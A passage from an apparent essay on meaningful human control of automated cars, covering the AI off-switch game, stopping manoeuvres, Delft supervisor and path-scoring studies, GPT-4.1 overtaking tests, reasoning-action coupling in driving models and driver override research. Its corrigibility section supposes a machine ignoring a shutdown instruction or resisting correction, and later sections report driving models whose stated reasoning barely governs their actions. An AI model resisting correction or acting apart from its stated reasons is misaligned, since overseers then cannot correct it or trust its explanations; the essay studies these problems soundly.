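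A car could divide decisions in a similar way. It would refuse to overtake when it detected a van, and ask the passenger only when the lane looked clear and the remaining question was whether the delay mattered. Garber and colleagues also show that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. This will rarely be possible during a manoeuvre, because the car has only a few seconds to explain what its sensors have detected. Giving the person more information, but not all of it, sometimes makes it best for the machine to defer less.

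### A few seconds to answer

Time affects both c and e. If a passenger takes six seconds to look up, understand the question and reply, a van approaching at 60 km/h has come 100 metres closer, and the answer may be out of date. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model people who have limited time or can barely tell two options apart, and so may choose at random. They also consider people who find two options incomparable. Such a passenger might honestly answer "either", which gives the car no instruction.

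The car could ask earlier, when it first catches up with the cyclist. The passenger might approve a conditional plan, such as passing if the car can see 300 metres of clear road. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on machines that learn a person's wishes by interacting with them, explains that people find long plans harder to evaluate than single actions, so fewer questions may mean more mistakes. But asking before every small step would make the machine practically useless.

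The essay also shows that a person needs more answers than "yes" and "switch off" when the game has many rounds. A machine told to switch off in the first of 100 rounds has a reason to ignore the instruction, because it may still be able to do something useful in the other 99. Adding a third answer, "wait", removes the problem as long as the person answers rationally. A passenger likewise needs one way to say "don't pass here" and another to say "end the trip".

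### Making obedience a rule

Designers could avoid these calculations by requiring the car to obey. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving a machine separate objectives in strict order, with deference to people near the top and the task at the bottom. The machine then defers because of the ranking, not because it is unsure of its goal.

Ryan Carey's 2017 reply to the off-switch game, as summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), argues that a machine with wrong beliefs about a person's values or rationality may resist correction even though it is uncertain. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends looking for guarantees that depend on less, such as one small, verified part working correctly. A brake pedal that always overrides the software comes close to this. A rulebook could also put "obey a request to stop" above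 everything else, but its designers would still have to decide what the car does when it obeys.

### Stopping is not neutral in traffic

In the game, switching off has a value of 0, which is harmless in itself because designers can measure everything else relative to it. But a moving car has several ways of stopping, and their values change from second to second. A person's "no" to overtaking a cyclist means staying behind if the car hasn't pulled out yet, but it may mean braking in the opposite lane if the car is already alongside the cyclist.

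If stopping halfway through overtaking is worth −6 and finishing is worth −4 when overtaking was a mistake, finishing is still better, so a perfect judge would never stop the car. Asking a person after the car has pulled out therefore gains nothing, and every mistaken order to stop makes things worse. The car should ask before it pulls out. Once it has started, a passenger's objection should count mainly if it gives the car new information, such as that a van is coming.

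"Minimal risk condition" is engineers' term for the state a vehicle enters when it can't continue as planned. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous and describes a proposed hierarchy of stopping places, from an active traffic lane to a wide shoulder, a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. Under the British standards body's definition (BSI, *Minimal risk condition*), the right choice also depends on the road and the fault. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar might stop immediately.

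*Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that stopping is riskier on a motorway than on a slower road because the other traffic is moving much faster. A car that stops in a motorway lane has a strong reason to rejoin the traffic or reach the shoulder. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that stopping doesn't necessarily make the risk acceptable, and that a vehicle has to take account of its surroundings to minimise risk. On the cyclist's road, a car that stopped in its lane just past a bend would risk being hit by the next car to come round.

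A stopped car can also endanger people who never come near it. Leong's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (July 2026) reported a crackdown by the American road-safety regulator on driverless cars that obstruct emergency services. If an ambulance came up behind the car and the cyclist, a nervous passenger who pressed "stop" could block the ambulance.

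## Can the car check its own plans against human reasons on the road?

Asking a person takes several seconds, and the person who answers may be thinking only of their own trip. A car could avoid both problems by checking its plans, as it drives, against a model of what the people around it care about. Researchers at Delft have tried this for the case of the car behind the cyclist in two ways, with formulas and with an AI model that reads a written list of reasons.

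### A supervisor for the planner

Suryana and colleagues added a layer of software, which they call a supervision framework, to the ordinary planner that had kept the car behind the cyclist all the way. At every time step, the framework calculates how well the car's behaviour fits the reasons of a policymaker, the cyclist and the driver, on a scale from 0 (complete dissatisfaction) to 1 (full satisfaction). It doesn't steer or choose paths.

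Each reason has to become something the car can measure. The policymaker's score depends on how far the car is over the centre line, the cyclist's on how close the car is and for how long, and the driver's on the time spent stuck behind the bicycle.

| Reason | Score is 1 while | Score after that | Score reaches 0.7 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: lane rule | The car is on its own side | e^(−0.2 × metres over the line) | 1.78 m over the line |
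| Cyclist: safety | The car is more than 8 m away | e^(−0.2 × (8 − distance)) | 6.22 m away |
| Cyclist: comfort | The car has spent under 5 s within 8 m, or is now farther away | e^(−0.2 × (seconds − 5)) | 6.78 s |
| Driver: progress | The car has spent under 10 s within 12 m, or is now farther away | e^(−0.2 × (seconds − 10)) | 11.78 s |

The cyclist's overall score is safety multiplied by comfort. (The safety formula in the original paper has a reversed sign, which would produce scores above 1. The formula is correct in a companion paper.) The limits of 8 and 12 metres and 5 and 10 seconds draw on studies of how cyclists and drivers behave. The 0.2 sets how fast a score drops once the car passes a limit. All the formulas use this value, so every score reaches 0.7 at 1.78 metres or seconds past its limit, and coming a metre too close to the cyclist counts the same as staying a second too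 long.

If any of the three scores falls below 0.7, the supervisor makes the planner search again. For the new search, the planner can temporarily lower w₄, its penalty for entering prohibited areas, so it may choose a path across the double line.

### Eighteen seconds instead of 35

Without the supervisor, the simulated car reached its goal in 35 seconds. The driver's score began to drop after about 10 seconds and was close to zero by the end, while the cyclist's went up and down but drifted lower. The policymaker's score stayed high throughout.

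With the supervisor, the car also followed the cyclist for the first 11 seconds. Then the driver's score fell below the threshold, and at 11.5 seconds the planner produced a new path that briefly crossed into the other lane and came back. The cyclist's and the policymaker's scores dipped while the car overtook, then all three scores returned to 1. The car arrived after 18 seconds.

The driver's formula gives a slightly different moment for the trigger:

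e^(−0.2 × (t − 10)) = 0.7, so t = 10 + 0.357 ÷ 0.2 = 11.78 seconds

At 11.5 seconds the score should still be 0.74. The quarter-second error may be rounding, but a car that started farther back should have crossed the threshold later than 11.78 seconds, because the driver's clock runs only while the car is within 12 metres of the cyclist.

It is also a little surprising that the driver's score triggered the search. Under these formulas, the cyclist's score should trigger it sooner, after only 6.78 seconds with a car within 8 metres. Presumably the car kept stopping and starting, which repeatedly widened the gap and paused the cyclist's timer.

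### What the scores miss

Suryana and colleagues explain that a low threshold delays the response and a high one makes the car replan too often. In this scene the choice makes little difference. A threshold of 0.9 would have triggered the search after 10.5 seconds and one of 0.5 after 13.5. The timing depends mostly on the 10 seconds of patience, which is the same for a commuter who is late and for one who is in no hurry.

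The policymaker's score is the strangest of the three because a car can pass the check while driving down the exact middle of the oncoming lane. The lanes in the companion study are 3.5 metres wide, so that car is 1.75 metres over the line and scores e^(−0.35), or 0.705, which is just enough to pass. The score would be the same if the car stayed there for a mile. The planner would normally bring the car back, but the check that is supposed to represent the lawmaker would not require it to.

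The formula also doesn't account for poor visibility, the usual reason for a double line. It measures how far the car is over the line but not how much of the road its sensors can see. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds don't capture how a human driver decides whether it is safe to pass when there is oncoming traffic or the road is hilly.

Overtaking also has trouble passing the check. A car 2 metres from the cyclist has a safety score of 0.30. A score of 0.7 requires 6.22 metres, and a road with two 3.5-metre lanes is too narrow for that. Taken literally, the rule would make the car search again at the worst time, while it was alongside the cyclist in the wrong lane.

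The larger problem is that when a low score shows that somebody's reasons are going unmet, the planner lowers the penalty for crossing the line, no matter whose reasons they are. This makes sense when the driver has waited too long, but it would be the wrong response if the policymaker's score had triggered the search. Suryana and colleagues say that the supervisor detects conflicts between reasons but doesn't resolve them, and they leave the choice between alternatives to later work.

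Still, unlike the ordinary planner, the supervisor gives the cyclist's unease some weight during the trip and records which score fell and when. An investigator could use that record to establish that the car crossed the line because the driver had waited too long, which would be much harder to work out from a single cost total.

### Scoring whole paths

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to choose a path, which the supervisor leaves open. When a score falls below 0.7, the planner generates several candidate paths, and the software compares how well each one fits everyone's reasons from start to finish.

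For each path, the software calculates the policymaker's, driver's and cyclist's scores at every time step and averages them over the whole path. It then combines the averages:

score of a path = B × (w₁ × policymaker + w₂ × driver + w₃ × cyclist)

The weights add up to 1 and represent how much each person's reasons count. B is a balance factor, which is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is 0. It is meant to discourage designers from ignoring anyone.

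The team tested this in a scenario with a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The four candidate plans were to overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or to stay behind. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

Few cyclists would be happy with that result, which is probably due to the averaging. Suppose a path lasts 18 seconds and the car is alongside the cyclist for two of them. Under the supervisor's formulas, passing at 1 metre instead of 3 lowers the cyclist's safety score for those two seconds from 0.37 to 0.25, but the average over the whole path only falls from 0.93 to 0.92. If passing at 3 metres takes the car 2 metres over the line for the same two seconds, the policymaker's average drops from 1 to 0.96, so the close pass scores better overall. Averaging gives a brief danger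 little weight, and close passes are nearly always brief. Using the cyclist's score at the worst moment instead would avoid this.

The balance factor doesn't help the cyclist either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number and can't change which one ranks first. (For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the paper's example reports B as 0.487, but the printed formula gives 0.404. The higher figure results from leaving out one of the divisions.) The factor could still help a regulator compare companies' weights.

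The small gap ranks first when the driver is given the most weight, the large gap when the cyclist is, and staying behind when the policymaker is. Near the points where the ranking changes, a slight change in weight switches the car to a different manoeuvre, much as moving W from 39 to 41 did. The method therefore resolves the conflict that the supervisor only detects, but somebody has to choose the weights beforehand. The researchers used equal weights as a starting point and say that the framework doesn't determine which weights are ethically right.

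The most promising use of path scoring may be to work backwards from the path a car took to the weights that would have made it the best choice. Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could do this when approving a vehicle, without seeing the company's code. It would be especially helpful for cars that learned to drive from recordings, since nobody specified weights for them. The assessor and the company would first have to agree on the formulas, and the researchers point out that the police may regard legality as all or nothing, whereas the formula lowers its score gradually.

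### Giving the reasons to a vision-language model

Formulas can only cover reasons that somebody has turned into measurements. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, could in principle work from reasons in plain English. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model's decisions respond to reasons at all. It changed the reasons and the situation and recorded whether the decision changed, because language models can write a persuasive justification for a choice they would have made anyway.

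The researchers gave three OpenAI models a simulated dashboard view of the cyclist, along with the speeds, distances and lane width. The car had been following for 24 seconds and the opposite lane was empty. Each model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. In some runs it also received the 13 categories of reasons from the expert interviews, written as a policy in which avoiding physical harm always comes first and the other reasons are open to trade-offs. They ran each version 30 times because these models don't always give the same answer.

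| Instructions | GPT-4.1 overtook | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Task and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Task and reasons, thinking step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Task and reasons, comparing both options in turn | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, all three models stayed behind every time, even when told to think step by step or to compare the options. When given the reasons, the largest model usually overtook. All 360 GPT-4.1 answers that the team checked from the two more elaborate prompts stated that crossing the double line was illegal, so a failure to recognize the law doesn't explain the overtaking.

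It is less clear which reasons made the difference, since the models received either all 13 or none. The list also came from the same interviews as the answer the researchers treated as correct, which was to overtake. A model that reads the policy and then overtakes may be following instructions more than weighing reasons. A useful comparison would have been an equally long list that favored obeying the law.

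### Oncoming cars, following cars and passengers in a hurry

The researchers then changed the scene for GPT-4.1, and also varied whether it could explain itself at any length or only in a few sentences. These are the results for the prompt that made it compare both options:

| Scene | Overtook, unlimited explanation | Overtook, a few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Empty opposite lane | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 93% | 0% |
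| Empty opposite lane, another car behind | 40% | 3% |

With unlimited space, the model overtook more often when a car was coming than when the lane was empty, though an oncoming car is surely no reason to overtake more. Overtaking then wasn't necessarily reckless, since human drivers in an earlier study passed cyclists with an average of only about 3.3 seconds to spare.

With the step-by-step prompt, the model overtook in only 30% of the runs with an oncoming car. The researchers counted this against the prompt because the model's choices matched the experts' less often, and they used the other prompt for the rest of the study. But the experts had judged a scene with an empty lane, so on that evidence the rejected prompt was the more sensible one.

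They went on to test the chosen prompt in 120 combinations of circumstances, all with an oncoming car, and fitted a statistical model to the 3,600 answers. The starting point was a car 1.7 seconds from collision, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 seconds spent following the cyclist, and unlimited explanation. The fitted chance of overtaking there is 12%, although in the runs themselves it was close to zero. From that starting point:

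- With 8.5 seconds to collision instead of 1.7, the chance rises to 74%.
- With another vehicle behind the car, it rises to 35%.
- With a passenger in a hurry, it falls to 6%.
- With 24 seconds spent behind the cyclist instead of 12, it stays at about 12%.
- With an explanation of only a few sentences, it falls to 0.2%.

The model responds to the oncoming car's distance as one would hope. Its response to the vehicle behind is harder to interpret. Suryana and colleagues compare it to the social pressure that human drivers feel, but when the opposite lane was empty, a vehicle behind made the model less likely to overtake. A human driver might have a reason to treat the two cases differently, though it isn't obvious what.

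A passenger's hurry made the model less likely to overtake. Even with the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, it lowered the fitted chance of overtaking from 74% to 55%. The policy in the prompt listed efficiency as a reason for getting on with the trip, and a model that tracked this reason would not become less likely to overtake when the reason got stronger. Some people would welcome the caution, since a late passenger is a poor excuse for crossing a double line. A designer who wanted the car to resist pressure from passengers could say so in the policy, and then the model's caution would be evidence of tracking.

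The two Delft systems respond differently to waiting time, although both are supposed to respond to the same human reasons in the same scene. The supervisor crosses the line only because the driver has waited for nearly 12 seconds. Waiting time had no detectable effect on the language model, which was about as likely to overtake after 12 seconds as after 24.

Telling the model to be brief had the biggest effect, cutting the odds of overtaking by a factor of about 66. Varying the distance to the oncoming car across its full range changed the odds by a factor of about 20. The length of an explanation isn't a reason for or against passing a cyclist, so if it matters more than the approaching car, the model is responding only partly to human reasons. An engineer who shortened the answers to save money could then change the car's ethical decisions without noticing.

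GPT-4.1 took about 17 to 20 seconds to answer with unlimited space and 4 to 6 seconds when limited to a few sentences. In the scene with the oncoming car, the long answer took 19.6 seconds on average, by which time that car would have passed. When the researchers connected the model to a moving car in a simulator, they used the short version and asked each question twice, with a third attempt to break any tie. The car overtook when the lane was empty and stayed behind when it wasn't. That is sensible behaviour, but the other reasons hardly counted in the version fast enough to drive with. With short answers, the model almost never overtook in front of an oncoming car, whatever else was going on.

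### Newer driving models

These percentages come from old models. GPT-5.2 was already available when the researchers wrote the paper, but they left it out because of cost and access. The same test works on any newer model because it needs only the inputs and the decisions.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle either, because some newer models produce a path themselves. Alpamayo, from the chip company Nvidia, is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and text into driving. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), it receives a preset text prompt with its camera images, writes out its reasoning and then generates a path. *FlashDrive* (2026) measured about 0.70 seconds for the whole process and cut that to 0.16 seconds with faster software.

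Alpamayo's written reasoning links each decision to its causes, such as slowing down because of a speed bump. If the car acts on this reasoning, a designer could check its reasons on the road and perhaps correct them. But the design doesn't guarantee that the car will act on it. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a path generator that uses both the text and what the model has extracted from the images, so it can find a path without relying on the stated reason.

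Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much a model's written reasoning affects its path by rewriting that reasoning. For example, if a model had written that it would nudge right around a stopped truck, they changed "right" to "left" and had it generate a new path from the same images. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, in case any change of wording moved the path. In the newer version, Alpamayo-1.5, reversing the written decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres, while blanking out the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. In another model, AutoVLA, deleting the reasoning had a larger effect than contradicting it.

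They also compared what the models wrote with what they did when nobody interfered. AutoVLA ended on the side it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. Some of these mismatches may come from the measure, since a car that nudges right on a road that bends left can still finish to the left. Even so, Alpamayo's paths after "left" and after "right" ended a centimetre apart at the median, while AutoVLA's ended 7 metres apart.

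Another test supports this conclusion. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene were affecting the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The models' scores on these questions had essentially no correlation with how well they predicted paths. In one scene, the researchers replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory instructions, and its path did not change at all. This was only one scene, and Manalu and colleagues found a small effect across 349 driving events, so the link between Alpamayo's stated reasoning and its driving is probably weak rather than absent.

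Training may be part of the problem. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes how its developers produce reasons for a driving model to learn from. They work out from a recording what the vehicle did, prompt several vision-language models for possible reasons, and keep the explanation on which the models agree most. If a driver swung wide around a cyclist, the driver may have done so out of kindness, out of habit or to avoid a pothole, and the recording doesn't settle which. A model trained on such recordings and explanations learns reasons people would find plausible, which aren't always the driver's actual reasons.

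Some developers are moving away from written reasons. The 2026 survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* describes models that reason in forms closer to driving, such as spatial representations of the scene. These forms may connect better to the path the car takes, but they would be harder for a legislator or a cyclist to read and object to.

### Does an internal check count as human input?

On the Delft theory, a car can check its own plans against human reasons, since tracking doesn't require a human to be present. Wood (2025) defends autonomous weapons on similar grounds, arguing that limits people set beforehand can keep both control and responsibility clear. An automated supervisor that responds to a cyclist's discomfort within a fraction of a second may well track human reasons better than a distracted commuter who has to press a button.

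But nobody on the road has any input into the supervisor. Engineers choose the 8 metres, the 10 seconds, the 0.2 and the 0.7 before the car leaves the factory, and somebody writes the list of 13 reasons and decides how long the answers should be. During the trip the penalty for crossing the line can fall, but only by a fixed rule. If the passenger's meeting moves to the afternoon, the driver's score will still start falling after 10 seconds. The supervisor is therefore best understood as a more detailed fixed specification. It improves on a constant W where the problem was a wrong weight, because it gives waiting more weight as time passes. It doesn't fix omissions, so an ambulance behind the car wouldn't change any of the three scores.

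A vision-language model has a better chance than formulas of recognising things the engineers didn't think of, such as an ambulance or a farmer waving traffic back. Newer models may well do this better than GPT-4.1 did. A company would still have to show that the model responds to such things in the right direction, and that its driving follows from its stated reasons. Suryana, whose doctoral thesis covers the supervisor and the path scoring, doubts that anyone will ever be able to say "This system is fully under meaningful human control", and instead treats the idea as a guide for design.

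The supervisor's trigger may also be better used to ask a person for a decision. When the driver's score is falling and the policymaker's can stay high only if the car keeps waiting, the formulas can't settle the conflict, and if Kozlovski is right, the reasons themselves may not settle it either. In the simulation, the designers had already decided that the response would be to reduce the penalty for crossing. The car would have time to ask, because the driver's score starts to fall at 10 seconds and doesn't reach the threshold until almost 12, and the designers could set an earlier warning if two seconds is too short. The formulas would then only have to detect that a decision is needed, which they do fairly well.

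## Can a driver's override supply the missing judgement?

The driver of a partially automated car can intervene without waiting to be asked. A driver who sees an ambulance in the mirror, or who is tired of following a cyclist, can override the software by braking, accelerating or steering. The override can bring in reasons that the planner lacks, provided the driver notices the problem in time and judges it well.

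### Taking turns or steering together

A driver and a car's software can divide the steering in two ways. In traded control, they steer at different times, and the driver takes over by turning the wheel firmly enough. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel at once, so the driver can feel which way the software is steering and either follow or resist.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built simple versions of traded and shared control for a driving simulator in Delft. In the traded version, the software stopped steering when the driver's turning force passed 0.2 newton-metres, about what a small apple hanging from the side of the wheel would exert. It gradually resumed steering once the driver's force had stayed below that level for a second. In the shared version, the software never stopped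 steering, and the driver corrected it by pushing against it on the wheel.

Both traded and shared control would be awkward behind the cyclist if the software's plan was to keep the car in its lane. Under traded control, if the driver swung out and then relaxed their grip, the car would start to steer back after a second, perhaps while the cyclist was still alongside. A car can avoid this by leaving the automation off until the driver switches it on again. Under shared control, the driver would have to hold the wheel against a steady pull until the car had passed the cyclist. More generally, a driver who disagrees with the car's plan, and not just with its aim, needs a way to give the car a new plan.

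*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022) lists six common problems with automation: drivers lose track of the road or the car's mode, lose skills, have uneven workloads, change their behaviour, rely on the automation too much, or refuse to use it. One of its authors argues that haptic shared control may remedy these problems, presumably because a driver who never stops steering is less likely to stop paying attention.

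### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcyclist

George and colleagues compared the two modes by having 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and academics, drive along a virtual country road. The car held 50 km/h and the other traffic travelled at 40, so the participants repeatedly had to move into the oncoming lane to overtake. They could steer but had no pedals. Each participant drove once by hand and then eight times with automation, four times in each mode.

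On every automated drive, the software steered towards a motorcyclist as if its sensors had missed the rider, and gave no warning. Engineers call this a silent failure. The participants knew that the system might misread objects and that they had to step in if it drove unsafely. After each drive they rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as whether they had sufficient control and whether the car had understood their intentions. Five of the statements were based on the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived from the Delft theory.

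Drivers reacted faster under shared control than under traded control, with a large difference of 1.33 standard deviations. They also needed less force and kept a somewhat larger safety margin from the motorcyclist.

Some of the difference in reaction times may come from how the researchers measured them. Under traded control, a reaction began when the driver took over the steering. Under shared control, it began when the driver and the software pushed in opposite directions, so a driver who was just holding the wheel straight could count as reacting as soon as the software began to swerve. The safety margin, which doesn't have this problem, also favoured shared control, but only by about a third of a standard deviation.

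The researchers then tested 15 predicted links between what drivers did and how they rated the drive. They found support for only one, that the more a driver's steering had conflicted with the software's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control, a statistically significant link but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

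Shared control produced both the stronger sense of control and the faster reactions, which doesn't fit the idea that feeling in control made drivers complacent and slow to react. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. The link between feeling in control and reacting late could also be due to chance, since they ran 15 tests. A standard correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.003. The result about fighting over the wheel is below that threshold, at 0.001, but the one about slow reactions isn't, at 0.014.

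The ratings are questionable evidence of real control. The software followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to anyone, so drivers who felt understood were responding to how the wheel felt. A company that measured tracking by asking drivers about their experience could get a good score for a car that doesn't respond to their reasons.

George and colleagues present the study mainly as a trial of their method, because the sample was small, young and academic, and the automation was crude. There was also no risk of injury. The results may overstate how well drivers perform, because the automation failed on every drive and each drive lasted less than two minutes. A driver whose car has worked well for months is unlikely to be as alert.

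### What Tesla drivers reported

Interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both Level 2 systems, cover a longer period. The researchers recruited these users mainly through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen its Beta users partly by their safety scores, so the interviewees were probably keener and more careful than most drivers. Two papers use 99 of these interviews to assess whether the cars were under meaningful human control.

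Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a driving task near words about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want. The table totals their counts.

| Task | Car followed the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 20 | 3 |
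| Changing lanes | 13 | 9 |
| Braking | 28 | 35 |
| Accelerating | 3 | 14 |

These are counts of remarks, not failure rates, and people may be more likely to mention what annoyed them. Still, the car did best at staying in its lane, where drivers hardly disagree about what it should do, and worse at braking and accelerating, which depend more on judgements about other people in traffic.

In all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not followed their reasons. But in another 13 passages, drivers felt safe even though the car had not followed their reasons, and some explained that they could easily step in. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator to cancel sudden braking. Another braked manually whenever the car slowed too late for a stop sign, and had never felt unsafe. Others assumed the car knew better than they did. An easy override can therefore make people comfortable with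 a car that often gets things wrong. According to the Delft theory, the car and driver together may still track the driver's reasons, but only while the driver is paying attention.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, asked whether four safety features had worked as Tesla intended. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring matched Tesla's description and satisfied the driver in more than 80% of the passages about them. Automatic braking and collision warnings had a mixed record. Automatic braking kept one driver from hitting a car that had stopped suddenly, but other drivers described cars that failed to detect debris on the highway or braked for no reason.

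One driver complained that the car kept to its lane but passed parked vehicles so closely that the driver felt very unsafe. The feature worked as the manufacturer expected but did not meet the driver's expectations. A cyclist passed that closely would have had a stronger complaint and no way to override the car.

Drivers were most ready to intervene when they trusted the car least. Twenty-eight drivers said their readiness depended on which system they were using. They generally stayed alert with Full Self-Driving Beta, which could drive on city streets, and relaxed with Autopilot on the highway. One driver no longer paid full attention on familiar roads, and another occasionally jiggled the wheel to silence the car's reminders.

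Nineteen drivers accepted that they were responsible for the car, and one expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. The paper reports no opposing theme, but it kept only themes that at least five people raised, so we don't know what the other 80 thought. Tesla had told these drivers in writing that they were responsible, so some may just have been repeating the terms. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the systems did not fully meet the conditions for meaningful human control, partly because drivers who knew they had to stay ready didn't always do so.

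The interviews date from 2023 or earlier, and the software has improved a lot since then, so the complaints about braking may be out of date. Inattention may have become a bigger problem, because drivers have less reason to watch a car that makes fewer mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

### How long does a driver need?

Most research on how quickly drivers can take over is about Level 3, where the car warns them first. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the warning to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. An earlier analysis they cite found an average of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.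 In one experiment, young drivers took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic. A minority of drivers take much longer than average, so a warning timed for the average driver will give some people too little time.

Drivers also need time after that first input to deal with whatever caused the warning. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a margin of 6 seconds, or about 9 seconds in total, from studies that recommended a particular warning time. A much earlier warning isn't necessarily better, because drivers may take it for a false alarm. An older review by Banks, Shaw and Large, *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, cites evidence that drivers can take 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation hands over control.

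The table compares these times with the time available in three situations. For the car that is already passing, I assume that the car travels at 30 km/h and the cyclist at 15 km/h, and that the car has to get from 8 metres behind the cyclist to 8 metres ahead.

| Situation | Time available | Enough for an average first input (2.7 s)? | Enough for a 9-second warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable crash | 1–2 seconds | No | No |
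| Car already passing the cyclist | About 4 seconds | Yes, but with little left over | No |
| Car waiting behind the cyclist | Up to several minutes | Yes | Yes |

Even a driver who needs 40 seconds to settle back into driving could therefore decide about overtaking while the car waits.

Noticing that there is a decision to make is harder for the driver. The times in the review are measured from a warning, but a car that is about to squeeze past a cyclist gives no warning if its software has detected no problem. The driver may not be watching either. On the trip that ended in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes, according to the official investigation cited by Banks and colleagues.

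Drivers usually notice when the car is too cautious, because they get bored and worry about being late. They have much less to alert them when the car is about to pass too close to a cyclist. An override is therefore better at correcting excessive caution than excessive risk, and it serves the driver's own reasons better than the cyclist's.

### Blame without control

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who supervise automation can end up taking the blame when a complex system fails, even though they had little control over it. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

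In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and the operators relied on misleading readings, but the press blamed human error in its headlines.

Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. The control sticks didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Elish adds that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that standard, a handover that then goes wrong can only be the pilot's failure.

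Elish discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, but left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down.

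Elish accepts that operators in such cases make real mistakes, but objects that the blame stops with them and doesn't reach the designers, managers and regulators who made the mistakes likely. Operators don't always get the blame, though. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had established the cause over several months before the public heard about the case.

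The Therac-25 case implies that giving people an override makes them easier to blame, even if they have only two seconds to brake and hardly anyone could react in time. Drivers may accept that blame. In the Delft simulator, participants rated their own responsibility highly in both modes, and George and colleagues suggest that telling them they were responsible was enough to produce these ratings. Suryana and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed drivers disproportionately for crashes that the system's limits had made hard to prevent.

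By contrast, a driver who deliberately overrules the car to cross a double line knows the rule and has chosen to break it, so we can fairly hold them to account for the result. But a manufacturer can take advantage of this by setting W, the penalty its software assigns to crossing the line, so high that the software never crosses, knowing that impatient customers will do so themselves. The company then stays within the law, the driver pays the fine, and nobody has to say publicly when crossing is justified.

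### Can a better interface restore control?

Manufacturers can reply that these are design faults that can be fixed. George and colleagues recommend that cars make it effortless for the driver to step in, signal what the car is about to do through the wheel, a display or sound, and make clear who has authority. Some Tesla owners valued the screen that shows what the car has detected, because they could compare it with what they saw. Liang and colleagues want cars to predict how long a particular driver will need to take over in the current traffic and to time the warning accordingly.

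The simulator study gives this reply some support, since the same people handled the same kind of failure better when they shared the steering. But a car can't warn its driver about a motorcyclist it hasn't detected, however well it predicts the driver's reaction time. Shared control can help with these silent failures because the driver's hands are already on the wheel, but it also requires the customer to do some of the work they paid to avoid.

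Giving drivers more to do may not make them supervise better. Several Tesla owners said they watched the traffic more closely when they no longer had to keep the car in its lane, while others looked at the scenery. Shared control can also weaken a driver's sense of responsibility, as it did for one participant in the simulator who felt forced into certain moves.

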